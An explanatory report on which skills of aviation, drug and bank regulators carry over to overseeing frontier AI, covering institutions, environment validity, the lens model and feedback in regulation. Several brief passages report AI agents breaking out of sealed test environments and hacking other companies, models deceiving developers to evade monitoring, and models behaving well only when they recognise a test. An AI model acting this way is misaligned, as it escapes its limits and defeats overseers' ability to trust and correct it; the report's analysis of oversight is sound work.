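# Which skills of experienced regulators carry over to overseeing advanced AI

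## What regulators judge and what AI oversight asks them to judge

Regulatory expertise is the skill officials gain by deciding, case after case, whether a company's product or conduct is safe enough for the public. Engineers at aviation authorities certify aircraft, reviewers at medicines agencies assess new drugs, and examiners at bank supervisors inspect lenders. Since 2023 governments have set up offices to oversee the most capable AI systems, and in 2026 six large US companies promised to hire outside auditors. All of these bodies need people who can read a company's evidence critically. Von Knebel writes in *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief from the Canadian research institute Mila, that such people are hard to find because almost all of the knowledge is inside the AI firms, which pay more than governments do.

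Experienced regulators from other industries are obvious recruits for AI oversight. The psychology of expertise studies when practice improves judgement, so it can help identify which of their judgements deserve trust in the new job. Few studies directly examine regulators who have made this move, so most of the answer has to be inferred from their record in their old jobs and from research on other kinds of experts.

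### Three regulatory jobs

A certification engineer at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) works on a new aircraft for years before it carries a passenger. The agency and the manufacturer first agree which safety rules apply and how the company will show that it meets each one, by calculation, laboratory test or flight test. The engineer then reads failure analyses and test reports and watches some of the tests. For a failure that would destroy an airliner, the agency's guidance sets a target of about one occurrence in a billion flight hours. No test programme could confirm that rate directly, so much of the work is checking arguments. The agency also delegates many routine findings to engineers on the manufacturer's payroll, and must choose which ones to keep. Von Knebel counts this self-certification among the causes of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The agency then grants or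 withholds approval of the design. Afterwards the engineer learns of defects from airline reports and accident investigations, and the agency can order repairs across a fleet.

A drug reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) works in a team of physicians, statisticians, chemists and pharmacologists. By the time the team reviews a drug for approval, the company has run its trials, usually ending with large randomised comparisons whose design the agency saw in advance. Reviewers receive the study reports and usually the data on individual patients, so they can rerun the company's analysis. They check whether the measure of success changed midway through a trial, and whether bad outcomes are missing from the results because patients dropped out. The team recommends approval or refusal, and it can ask for further studies after the drug goes on sale. Doctors and patients also report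 side effects once the drug is in use. The agency learns much less from refusals, because the company often abandons the drug and nobody finds out whether it would have helped.

Aircraft and drugs are subject to approval regulation, under which a product may not proceed until a regulator accepts the required test results. Banks mostly come under supervision, which is continuing oversight by officials who have access to information and discretion to act. US bank examiners visit most banks every 12 to 18 months and keep permanent teams at the largest. They sample loan files, compare them with the bank's own risk grades, read board minutes and question managers. They then score the bank on areas including capital, liquidity and management quality, and decide whether to leave a weakness to the managers, demand a correction in writing or push for a formal order. The next examination shows whether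 the bank fixed the problem. When a bank fails, an inspector general reconstructs what the examiners saw and what they did about it.

### Three kinds of judgement

Regulators in different fields have to make the same three kinds of judgement. They decide whether evidence supports a claim. Because they cannot check everything, they also decide whether a company is candid and competent. Finally, they decide how large a risk is and when to act on it, often before the evidence is complete. The balance varies by job. A drug reviewer spends most of the day on evidence, while a bank examiner spends much of it assessing the people who run the bank. The table gives an example of each judgement in each job and its counterpart in AI oversight.

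| | Evidence | Company | Risk and timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification engineer | Does the analysis cover every way this part can fail? | Can the agency leave this check to the manufacturer's own engineers? | Should a fleet stop flying after one unexplained accident? |
| Drug reviewer | Does the trial show a real benefit? | Did the company report every harmful reaction? | Does a possible rare side effect justify waiting for another trial? |
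| Bank examiner | Do the loan files support the bank's own grades? | Do the managers understand the risks they run? | Does this weakness need a formal order now? |
| AI overseer | Do the tests show that a model lacks a dangerous ability? | Did the developer disclose every serious incident? | Should a release wait because of a harm that has never happened? |

### What an AI overseer has to examine

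A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers adjust a vast number of numerical settings, called weights, until a computer network predicts text and other data well. They then train it further on particular tasks and on examples of the behaviour they want. Nobody writes its abilities in line by line, so the developer has to test the model to learn what it can do. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) argues that researchers do not fully understand how these systems work or how to control them, and compares their complexity to that of living things. He adds that developers adjust the weights of models already in use almost weekly. An aircraft manufacturer, by contrast, needs fresh approval to change a certified design.

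An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. An agent can interfere with its own test, a problem that drug reviewers never face with a drug. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, mentions several cases in which developers' agents broke out of supposedly sealed test environments and hacked other companies.

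The main evidence about a model comes from evaluations, which are structured tests of what it can do or how it behaves. An evaluation may be a set of hard questions, a simulated computer network to break into, or a situation that gives the model a chance to misbehave. Developers can use the results in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British regulators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have relied on safety cases for decades. An AI developer might claim that its model cannot give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. It would support the claim with test results, an argument that the testers tried hard enough to draw the ability out, and a description of the safeguards in case the testers missed something. The overseer has to decide whether each step of the argument is sound.

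### Who oversees frontier AI in December 2026

The AI Security Institute does most of the British government's testing of AI models. The government set it up in 2023 to evaluate models and study their risks, but gave it no power to license or block them, and it has depended on companies for access. The European Union's AI Act goes further by placing duties on the makers of general-purpose models. Makers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also, among other things, evaluate them and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission, through its AI Office, has had the power to demand documents, run its own evaluations and impose fines.

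US federal testing is voluntary and largely secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains the procedure under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June. National security agencies build a classified benchmark of cyber ability. A model that passes the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government then asks a participating developer for up to 30 days' access before the model goes to its first trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. The White House finished a voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it as of September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

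The civilian testing centre, in the Commerce Department, is small and unsettled. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), "super intelligence" being the administration's term for AI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In November it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its reports on models. Two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a news report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House.

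States have filled part of the gap with binding law. California's law has applied since January 2026, and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) lists an Illinois law that starts in 2027. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must register, publish their safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to Spangler, developers must also file quarterly assessments of catastrophic risk. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general has created a separate unit to enforce the act.

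New York also placed its new AI oversight office, DIGIT, inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. The office can write rules as well as collect reports, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A financial regulator therefore now oversees large AI developers in every line of business.

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord at the end of September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It had no dates until 3 December. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and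 announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the controls are meant "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The published timetable also doesn't specify what an auditor has to know.

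Some people with regulatory experience hold posts in these arrangements, mostly at the top. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force that negotiated the deadlines. He once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US securities markets (Combs, 2026, *Donald Trump says Jay Clayton will lead AI 'super intelligence' task force*). One of his vice chairs on the task force, Andrew Ferguson, heads the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition agency. Running an agency is different work from reading its test reports or loan files, so these appointments are poor evidence on whether an examiner's skills carry over to AI. Marc Gilman, the first full-time hire at DIGIT, which might have seemed a natural place for a bank examiner to change fields, is a technology lawyer who had been head of compliance at an AI security company.

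### Transferring an institution and transferring a skill

Most of the argument about borrowing from other industries is about institutions, for example whether AI should have its own FDA. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks the United States has partly built one by accident. It cites an episode in which the White House invoked export controls against Anthropic's newest models and the company shut them down for weeks. Cato considers this de facto licensing, and worse than the FDA, which at least has to decide on technical grounds under a statute. Ball would rather have government authorise private bodies to certify developers. He also wants oversight to apply to the company, because a model changes too fast to be the unit of regulation. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) makes the more modest proposal that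 states could share confidential AI safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

Even if all of this is right, it doesn't show whether a particular drug reviewer would judge an AI evaluation well. The most systematic comparison of agencies has the same gap. *AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) ranked US federal agencies as possible case studies for AI regulation. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which examines national banks, ranked at the 99th percentile overall, the FDA at the 97th and the FAA at the 96th. But the "expertise" score was the share of an agency's employees with a doctorate, and several other scores came from counting words in its regulations. The FDA scored at percentile zero on attention to uncertainty, although its reviewers deal with statistical uncertainty every working day. The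 paper offers the ranking only as a way to choose cases for closer study, and because it describes agencies and their regulations, it cannot support a hiring decision.

Regulators' skills could easily carry over to AI when their institutions do not, or the reverse. If Cato is right that licensing would serve AI badly, a former drug reviewer working for an accord auditor might still notice that a developer had reported only its favourable test runs. Or Congress might create a well-designed licensing agency and staff it with people from aircraft regulation. Their sense of how much testing is enough might not carry over, because it comes from working with designs that stay fixed after testing.

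Some of a regulator's skills may carry over to AI oversight while others don't. Psychologists use the term fractionated expertise for being skilled at some tasks of a profession but having little or no skill at others. This matters for incident reports under the RAISE Act, which require several different judgments. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, reportable incidents include a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside any test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. The official who receives such a report has to decide whether the records show deception or an ordinary malfunction, whether the developer's account is complete, and whether the risk has materially increased.

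A former bank examiner has spent a career judging something close to whether a developer is being candid. Comparing a company's account with its records is also familiar, though these records are of a new kind. But nothing in banking resembles a product that deceives its maker, so the examiner has no past cases from which to judge how much such an event raises the chance of catastrophe. This assessment is inferred from the content of the two jobs, since nobody has published a test of examiners on reports like this one. The three decisions rest on different signs, and the examiner's past work taught some of those signs far better than others, so a quick, confident impression deserves more trust on some decisions than on others. An employer who asks only whether bank examiners are good at AI oversight will miss these differences.

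## Environment validity: when the signs an expert reads predict outcomes

A bank examiner may leave a meeting convinced that the managers are hiding something because an answer was vague or a loan grade looked generous. These are cues, observable signs from which an expert infers something that nobody can observe directly. The examiner's conviction deserves trust only if such cues actually accompany trouble at banks. Environment validity is how stably the available cues relate to the outcomes an expert is judging. Where it is very low, even a long career can't produce skill, because there is nothing dependable to learn.

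### Intuition as recognition

The best-known account of when to trust an expert's intuition comes from two psychologists who expected to disagree. One of them, Gary Klein, had studied fire commanders, who typically thought of one plan, imagined carrying it out, and then acted on it, usually with success. Other researchers in his field had interviewed nurses in neonatal intensive care who spotted dangerous infections before the blood tests did. The nurses couldn't explain how at first, but careful questioning revealed the signs they were using, a few of which were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

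Early in his career, Daniel Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and he felt sure he could tell how each would turn out. Results from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt certain about each new candidate.

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) adopts Herbert Simon's view that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". An intuition is a judgement that comes to mind without deliberate reasoning, because a cue in the situation calls up a memory that supplies the answer. Noticing that a friend looks tired works the same way. By one estimate, chess masters recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns on sight, and strong players need about ten years of serious play to learn them.

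If intuition is recognition, it can be skilled only when the environment contains valid cues and the person has had a real opportunity to learn them, through long practice and quick, clear feedback. In "wicked" environments, the feedback itself misleads. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters who know fires well but have never had the chance to learn the cues of a fire in a skyscraper whose steel frame has unexpectedly lost its heat shielding.

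Confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions for skilled intuition hold. Skilled and baseless intuitions come to mind in the same way, and Kahneman and Klein found no subjective sign that distinguishes them. People tend to feel confident when their information is consistent, whatever its quality, so several weak pieces of evidence that repeat one another can produce great confidence. For example, five reassuring documents from the same company department can make a regulator very confident even if the evidence in them is weak.

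### Validity, certainty and difficulty

A valid environment can still produce surprising outcomes. Good poker players lose plenty of hands, yet Kahneman and Klein count poker as highly valid because the cues reliably show which bets are favourable and players get better at finding them. A single right or wrong call therefore doesn't prove whether a regulator has skill, though a regulator may well take a lucky call as proof of it.

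A task's difficulty is separate from its validity. Chess is very hard and highly valid. Anyone can pick a share in a few seconds, but Kahneman and Klein put stock-picking close to zero validity, along with the long-range political forecasts that Philip Tetlock studied. If public information reliably showed which shares would rise, their prices would already have risen. Much of AI oversight is plainly difficult, but that alone doesn't settle whether anybody could become good at it.

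### Where expertise turns up

In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau reviewed the evidence on performance in many professions. Kahneman and Klein report that he found real expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, accountants, grain inspectors, insurance analysts and others. He found poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts.

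Shanteau compared the tasks and found that experts did well where outcomes were predictable and where they had plenty of experience and good feedback. They also did better when the thing they judged did not change. His list of favourable conditions also includes judging objects rather than human behaviour, facing similar problems repeatedly, and being able to break a problem into parts.

A certification engineer's work fits most of this description, since an aircraft design is an object and stays fixed once approved. AI oversight fits it only partly. Testers get repetition because they can give a model the same problem thousands of times, but developers keep changing their models, and much of what an overseer wants to know concerns behaviour. This comparison is an inference from Shanteau's list, which long predates the job of overseeing AI.

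Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists. Auditors are the closest of these to regulators. Shanteau told Kahneman and Klein that auditors might be expert with "hard" data, such as the money customers owe a company, but much less so with "soft" data, such as indications of fraud. The same audit can involve both. Kahneman and Klein believe that such fractionated expertise is the rule in professional life.

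### The lens model

Psychologists can put numbers on these ideas with the lens model, which grew out of the work of Egon Brunswik. He pictured a judge viewing the world through a lens made of imperfect cues. Suppose an examiner scores 200 banks for the losses they are likely to suffer next year. A statistician records a few cues for each bank, such as its capital and its share of bad loans, and a year later records the losses. The statistician then fits two simple formulas, each a weighted sum of the same cues. One predicts the losses and the other predicts the examiner's scores. The lens model equation connects them:

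r = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1−Re²) × √(1−Rs²)

Every term is a correlation, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

- r is the examiner's accuracy, the correlation between the scores and the actual losses.
- Re is the correlation between the actual losses and the formula that predicts them. It measures the validity of these cues.
- Rs is the correlation between the examiner's scores and the formula that predicts the scores. It measures how consistently the examiner uses the cues.
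- G is the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas. It is high when the examiner gives the cues roughly the weights they deserve.
- C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is positive when the examiner picks up something real that the formulas miss, such as a manager's evasiveness or a telling combination of cues.

If C is 0, an examiner in a familiar field with an Re of 0.9, an Rs of 0.9 and a G of 1 has an accuracy of 0.81. Suppose the same examiner moves to a field where the cues are weaker (Re of 0.4) and the old weights fit less well (G of 0.6). Accuracy falls to 0.22, even though the examiner's consistency (Rs) stays at 0.9. The examiner's scores accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in outcomes in the old job, but account for about 5% in the new one. The examiner may not notice the drop, since they are working as methodically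 as before.

These figures are invented, but the equation shows what training could improve. If the examiner learned the right weights for the new field, G would return to 1 and accuracy would rise to 0.36. Training could not raise accuracy above 0.4 while C is 0, because the cues predict outcomes no better than that. Exceeding that limit requires better cues, which in AI means better tests and better access.

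A veteran's hunches might also improve accuracy, through C. If C were 0.3, it would add about 0.06 to accuracy in the old field and 0.12 in the new one, where the formulas leave more unexplained. Weak measured cues are therefore not enough reason to dismiss intuition. But hunches help only if they track something real in the new field, and nobody has measured C for a regulator judging AI.

Consistency may improve judgement more than people expect. In a study that Kahneman and Klein describe, 29 clinicians judged from personality tests whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. The researcher, Lewis Goldberg, built a formula to imitate each clinician. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because a formula treats identical cases identically. This helps explain why mechanical prediction did well in a review of 136 comparisons with human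 judgement, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology. It was more accurate in 63, about as accurate in 65 and less accurate in 8. Kahneman and Klein conclude that formulas outperform people mainly where cues are weak, because people find weak cues hard to detect and to use consistently.

### What bank ratings predict

Bank supervision is a good test of environment validity because examiners leave a numerical record and banks either fail or survive. The environment contains valid cues. Correia, Luck and Verner (2024), in *Failing Banks*, followed most American commercial banks from 1863 to 2024. Failing banks typically had mounting losses, shrinking solvency and a growing reliance on expensive funding, so simple figures from published accounts predicted failure well.

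Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Supervising Failing Banks*, then tested the examiners. Their confidential data cover all commercial bank examinations in the United States from 2000 to 2023, more than 200,000 in total. The examinations covered around 10,000 banks, about 550 of which failed. Each examination produces a CAMELS rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The letters stand for capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk.

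The economists measured predictive accuracy by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a prediction ranks a bank that will fail within a year as riskier than one that won't, so a coin toss scores 50%. The examiners' ratings scored 96%. In the last year before failure, only 7% of ratings were a 1 or a 2, and 70% were a 5.

Bank ratings have high validity but, as in poker, they don't make the outcome certain. A bank with the worst rating had about a 30% chance of failing over the next three years, while a bank with one of the two best ratings (1 or 2) had almost no chance of failing.

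The examiners did much worse further in advance. Across the five years before failure, 52% of ratings were a 1 or a 2. The table compares the ratings with two predictions from published accounts, on data not used to fit the models. All three predictions account for the bank's age.

| When the bank fails | AUC of examiners' ratings | AUC of simple financial metrics | AUC of loan growth alone |
|---|---|---|---|
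| Within one year | 0.960 | 0.936 | 0.722 |
| In two to three years | 0.762 | 0.832 | 0.671 |
| In four to five years | 0.656 | 0.778 | 0.738 |

Four to five years ahead, a bank's loan growth predicted failure better than the examiners' overall rating did. The banks with the fastest loan growth were the most likely to fail, but their ratings were only slightly worse than other banks'. In lens model terms, loan growth was a valid and public cue, and examiners gave it too little weight in their ratings. Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) call the ratings "reactive, rather than proactive" in conference slides.

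The comparison is slightly unfair to the examiners, because the designers of the rating system meant a bad score to flag banks in danger of failing soon, and nobody asked examiners for a five-year forecast. Adding the ratings to the financial metrics also improved prediction at longer horizons, from 0.778 to 0.790 at four to five years. So the examiners knew a little about the distant future that the accounts didn't show.

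### When the judge also decides the outcome

The 96% figure is harder to interpret than a weather forecaster's record because American banks usually fail when officials decide to close them. Officials almost always do this on a Friday, the day the deposit insurer prefers, and only 28 of the 557 commercial bank failures since 2000 happened on another day. A rating of 5 therefore partly predicts what the examiner's own colleagues will do.

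Correia and colleagues estimated how much examiners' strictness affects bank failures. Many smaller banks alternate between state examiners and federal examiners, who are stricter. An accident of scheduling determined which of these banks had federal examiners in the 18 months after Lehman Brothers failed in 2008. Stricter supervision raised a bank's chance of failing during the crisis by 3.2 percentage points, in a sample where 3.4% of banks failed. Some banks that closed under strict examiners would evidently have stayed open under lenient ones.

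Examiners also affect the cues. After an examination, troubled banks often correct their accounts and admit to larger losses. At failing banks, equity (the owners' cushion against losses) fell by about 9% of assets over the final five years, and about 4 percentage points of that fall came with revisions to accounts already filed. The financial metrics therefore perform well partly because examiners made the figures more accurate. The 2025 abstract of *Supervising Failing Banks* began with the finding that supervisors anticipate most failures accurately. The abstract of the July 2026 revision instead begins with closure decisions that rest on "hard information", and adds that supervision partly produces that information.

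Ratings can also look less accurate than they are, because a bad rating may push a bank to raise capital and survive, and the rating then looks like a false alarm. The 96% is therefore an imperfect measure of foresight, and nobody knows how far off it is. It isn't simply circular, though, because officials mostly close banks whose equity has nearly gone, and somebody has to discover that. The four-to-five-year figures are probably less distorted, because officials don't plan closures that far ahead.

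### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after many depositors withdrew their money at once. It had put large sums into long-term securities, which lost value as interest rates rose. Much of its funding came from deposits above the federal insurance limit, whose owners had strong reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. Supervisors had given the bank a composite rating of 2, "satisfactory", and did not lower it until August 2022, seven months before the bank failed, according to the Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General (2023).

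The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* from its own review records that examiners repeatedly observed weak risk management at the bank between 2017 and 2021. Despite these warning signs, supervisors rated the bank's management satisfactory and its liquidity strong throughout those years. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* explains that supervisors, taking what it calls "a backward-looking perspective", kept the management rating because the bank was performing well and its weaknesses had not yet done any harm.

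One bank could be a fluke, but Gopalan and Granja (2024), in *How (in)effective was bank supervision during the 2022 Monetary Tightening?*, checked whether examiners had reacted the same way at other banks. They used confidential ratings and sorted banks into fifths by how exposed their assets were to rising interest rates. Before rates began to rise in March 2022, examiners downgraded the market-risk rating of about 6% of the banks they inspected, regardless of exposure. Afterwards, they downgraded 16% of banks in the most exposed fifth and 8% in the least exposed fifth.

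So examiners understood interest-rate risk. They were less likely to downgrade banks that relied heavily on derivatives, which can protect against it. But they acted only when the Federal Reserve did, after most banks had disclosed large losses on their securities. The composite rating hardly responded. A similar link between exposure and downgrades of the liquidity rating appeared when rates rose in 1988–89 and 1994–95.

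Examiners were not detectably more likely to downgrade banks that relied on uninsured deposits, the other half of Silicon Valley Bank's problem, although some of the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a large response. Their response to losses on securities also depended on where the losses appeared in the accounts. Banks have to show some of these losses on the balance sheet, but can report others only in the notes if they declare that they will hold the securities to maturity. Examiners downgraded banks for losses on the balance sheet from the spring of 2022, but for losses in the notes only in the first quarter of 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank failed.

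### Two levels of skill in the same job

Bank examiners are very good at recognising banks that are already in trouble but much worse at recognising banks that are heading for it. This is fractionated expertise, or skill at some of a profession's tasks but not others, and here it occurs within a single rating. Kahneman and Klein describe the same split among finance professionals, who get ample feedback on short-term judgements but little, late and ambiguous feedback on long-term ones. They add that success with short-term judgements can give people unearned confidence in their long-term ones.

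Incentives offer a competing explanation. An examiner who marks down a profitable, growing bank has a hard official decision to defend. Correia and colleagues point out that restraining a sound bank by mistake does economic and political harm. Granja and Gopalan (2025), in *How (In)active was Bank Supervision during the 2022 Monetary Tightening?*, conclude that supervisors had some understanding of interest-rate risk but did not act on it forcefully enough. The data don't show whether examiners missed a risk or saw it and held back. The difference matters for an AI office because more backing for early action could help a cautious examiner, but not one who had never learned the cues.

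On either explanation, the record is a reason for care when examiners judge a firm that is growing fast despite weak risk management. A frontier developer with soaring revenue, untidy risk management and no serious incident so far looks much like Silicon Valley Bank in 2021. An examiner who brought the habits of those years to AI would probably rate the developer satisfactory. This is an inference from banking, but the resemblance is close enough for an employer to ask candidates about it.

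Klein considers noticing that a case is abnormal a mark of real expertise. He found that weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists typically refuse to judge matters outside their field. He and Kahneman suggest that clear feedback and direct consequences for error teach experts to decline such judgments. If they are right, a certification engineer may be quicker than a bank examiner to admit that an AI question is unfamiliar, though no study has compared them.

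### Can anyone know the validity of a new field?

All of this advice seems to depend on knowing how valid an environment is, and nobody knows this for AI oversight. Kahneman and Klein admit that finding out is not always easy. It can take a lot of evidence, as in the bank study, where researchers needed 24 years of records and some 550 failures to learn how far ahead examiners could foresee a failure. No comparable record exists for catastrophes caused by AI, and oversight is meant to prevent the events that would produce one.

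A cue's validity depends on the outcome it is used to predict, and some outcomes in AI arrive quickly. An overseer could read a developer's test report and predict whether an independent team will get the same result, or whether outside attackers will defeat a safeguard within a month. A few hundred such predictions would give a usable estimate of how good the cues are. The estimate would need regular updating, because cues that work on this year's models may not work on next year's. It also wouldn't show whether the same cues predict a disaster.

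Reasoning about what causes an outcome can help an expert judge whether early signs predict it, even before any data exist. Kahneman and Klein reasoned this way when they judged it very likely that a burning building gives early signs of collapse, and unlikely that public information predicts a share price. An overseer can do the same with an AI evaluation. If a model knows how to make a dangerous chemical, determined questioning will probably bring the knowledge out, so a failure to find it is some evidence that the model lacks it. Honest behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of honesty elsewhere, because a model that can recognise tests may behave well only during them.

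Even if AI turns out to offer excellent cues, a regulator in their first month has had no chance to learn the new ones, so their intuition should not yet be trusted. They can still rely on cues that mean the same thing in AI as in their old field, such as a report that leaves out unfavourable test runs. For other judgements, an employer should ask the recruit to write out their reasoning, and treat a confident first impression as a reason to check.

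## Feedback: when experience improves judgement and when it only adds confidence

Regulators can benefit from valid cues only if they learn which cues are valid. To learn this, they need feedback, meaning information about whether their earlier judgements were right. Weather forecasters get feedback the next day. Regulators may wait years for it or never get it, and they can grow more confident even without it.

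### Kind and wicked environments

Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, retell the story of a physician at a New York hospital in the early twentieth century who was known for diagnosing typhoid fever very early. He believed the tongue showed signs of the disease, so he felt each patient's tongue before making his diagnosis. The patients he diagnosed always fell ill, because his hands were carrying the infection from one mouth to the next.

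Robin Hogarth, a psychologist, used this story in 2001 to introduce the idea of a wicked learning environment, where feedback is poor, misleading or missing. In a kind environment, feedback is accurate and plentiful. The 2015 paper makes the distinction more exact by separating the setting where people learn from the setting where they apply what they learned. The environment is kind if the cases in the two settings match, apart from chance differences, and wicked if they differ systematically.

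The paper's example is a personnel manager who chooses candidates by test score. The table lists the paper's six possibilities and adds a regulatory counterpart to each.

| How past cases compare with new ones | The personnel manager | A regulator |
|---|---|---|
| They match exactly (kind) | Scores predict performance perfectly | A calculation always gives the right load for a simple part |
| They match apart from chance (kind) | Scores predict performance imperfectly | A laboratory test usually shows how long a part will last |
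| Some past cases are missing (wicked) | The firm never hires low scorers, so the manager never sees how they would have done | Refused drugs never reach patients |
| New cases cover only part of the old range (wicked) | Strong candidates have stopped applying, and the manager doesn't know | The soundest banks have moved to another supervisor, and the examiner hasn't noticed |
| Something has distorted the past cases (wicked) | Excellent mentors improve everyone the manager hires | A strict warning keeps vulnerable patients off a drug, which then looks safe |
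| The two have nothing in common (wicked) | The manager goes by physical appearance | An inspector goes by how tidy the offices are |

More experience helps with chance differences between past cases and new ones, because they average out over many cases, but it does little for systematic differences. A manager who has hired 500 people knows no more about rejected candidates than one who has hired 50, but probably feels more confident. Hogarth and colleagues argue that people usually assume their past cases match the new ones. That assumption is easy to make, and even someone who knows that cases are missing may have no clear way to correct for them.

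### Why regulators get poor feedback

The feedback regulators get is sometimes late, sparse or ambiguous, which slows their learning. Sometimes it is selective or altered by their own actions, and they may then learn something false.

The most obvious problem with the feedback regulators get is that it often comes late. An airliner may fly for decades after an engineer approves its design, and a drug's rarer side effects may take years to appear. By then the official may have changed jobs or forgotten the reasoning behind the decision, so it is hard to tell which cue misled them.

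Feedback is also sparse, because serious failures are rare. Suppose a drug reviewer works on four applications a year for 20 years, the agency approves all 80 drugs, and each has a 4% chance of later being withdrawn for safety reasons. The reviewer would get about three clear lessons in a whole career, on average (80 × 0.04 = 3.2). These numbers are invented, but they show how hard it would be to judge skill from such a record. About one such reviewer in six would see no more than one withdrawal by luck alone. A better reviewer, whose drugs had a 2% chance of withdrawal, would still see three or more about one time in five.

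Even a withdrawal may not show whether the reviewer judged badly. The reviewer may have missed a sign of the side effect in the trial data, or the side effect may have been too rare for any trial of ordinary size to catch. The reviewer may also have argued against approval.

Regulators get selective feedback because they rarely learn whether a drug they refused was safe. Suppose an agency follows a reviewer's advice on 80 drugs, refusing 20 and approving 60, and 2 of the approved drugs prove harmful. The reviewer was visibly right about 58 of 60, but could have been right about anywhere from 58 to 78 of the full 80. Someone overseeing AI might be slightly better placed, since testers can keep examining a model that its developer holds back.

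Finally, regulators alter the outcomes they would need to learn from. The typhoid physician made his predictions come true, but regulators more often prevent theirs from coming true. If an engineer orders a repair across a fleet and no crash follows, the repair may have prevented one, or the aircraft may have been safe without it. The engineer can't tell which from years of safe flights alone.

### What blame teaches

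Officials also learn from praise and blame, which they receive unevenly. When an approved drug harms people, the victims can be identified and the agency has to explain itself. When a refusal or delay keeps a good drug from patients, most of them never find out. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) suggests that a rejection often just returns work to the company and carries much less risk to the agency's reputation. A reviewer who responds to blame will therefore lean towards refusing.

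Delay also hurts the agency, however. For years critics complained that the FDA was too slow, and in 1992 Congress let it collect fees from drug companies in exchange for meeting review deadlines. Carpenter and colleagues point out that everyone can see a missed deadline and that the penalty is certain and quick, while the damage from a poor decision is uncertain, hard to measure and slow to appear. The agency thus gets kind feedback about speed and wicked feedback about safety. Years of it could make reviewers very good at finishing on time without making them better at spotting dangerous drugs. This argument is based on incentives, not on measurements of what individual reviewers have learned.

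### Device inspectors who return to the same plant

*Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) tested whether experience makes regulators' verdicts more accurate. It compared 4,767 FDA inspections of medical device factories with 2,863 product recalls, using data on 2,244 plants from 2000 to 2006. The three possible verdicts were no action, voluntary action by the company and official action by the agency. If investigators can recognise a badly run plant, their worse verdicts should be followed by more recalls.

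The researchers used a Cox proportional hazards model. The hazard is the rate at which recalls occur at a given moment, and the model has the form

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Here h₀(t) is a baseline rate that can vary freely over time. Each x is a feature of the plant or the inspection, such as the verdict or the number of products or recent recalls. Each b shows how strongly its feature multiplies the baseline. The model allowed for repeated recalls at the same plant. It also let the effect of a verdict vary with how many times the investigator had visited the plant before, which is the relevant test here.

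According to Medical Xpress' *A fresh set of eyes* (2017), a good verdict from an investigator new to a plant predicted a 31% lower risk of recall than a bad one. When the same investigator came back, the verdict had no statistical relationship with later recalls. Regardless of the verdict, the recall hazard was 21% higher after an investigator's second visit than after the first, and 57% higher after the third.

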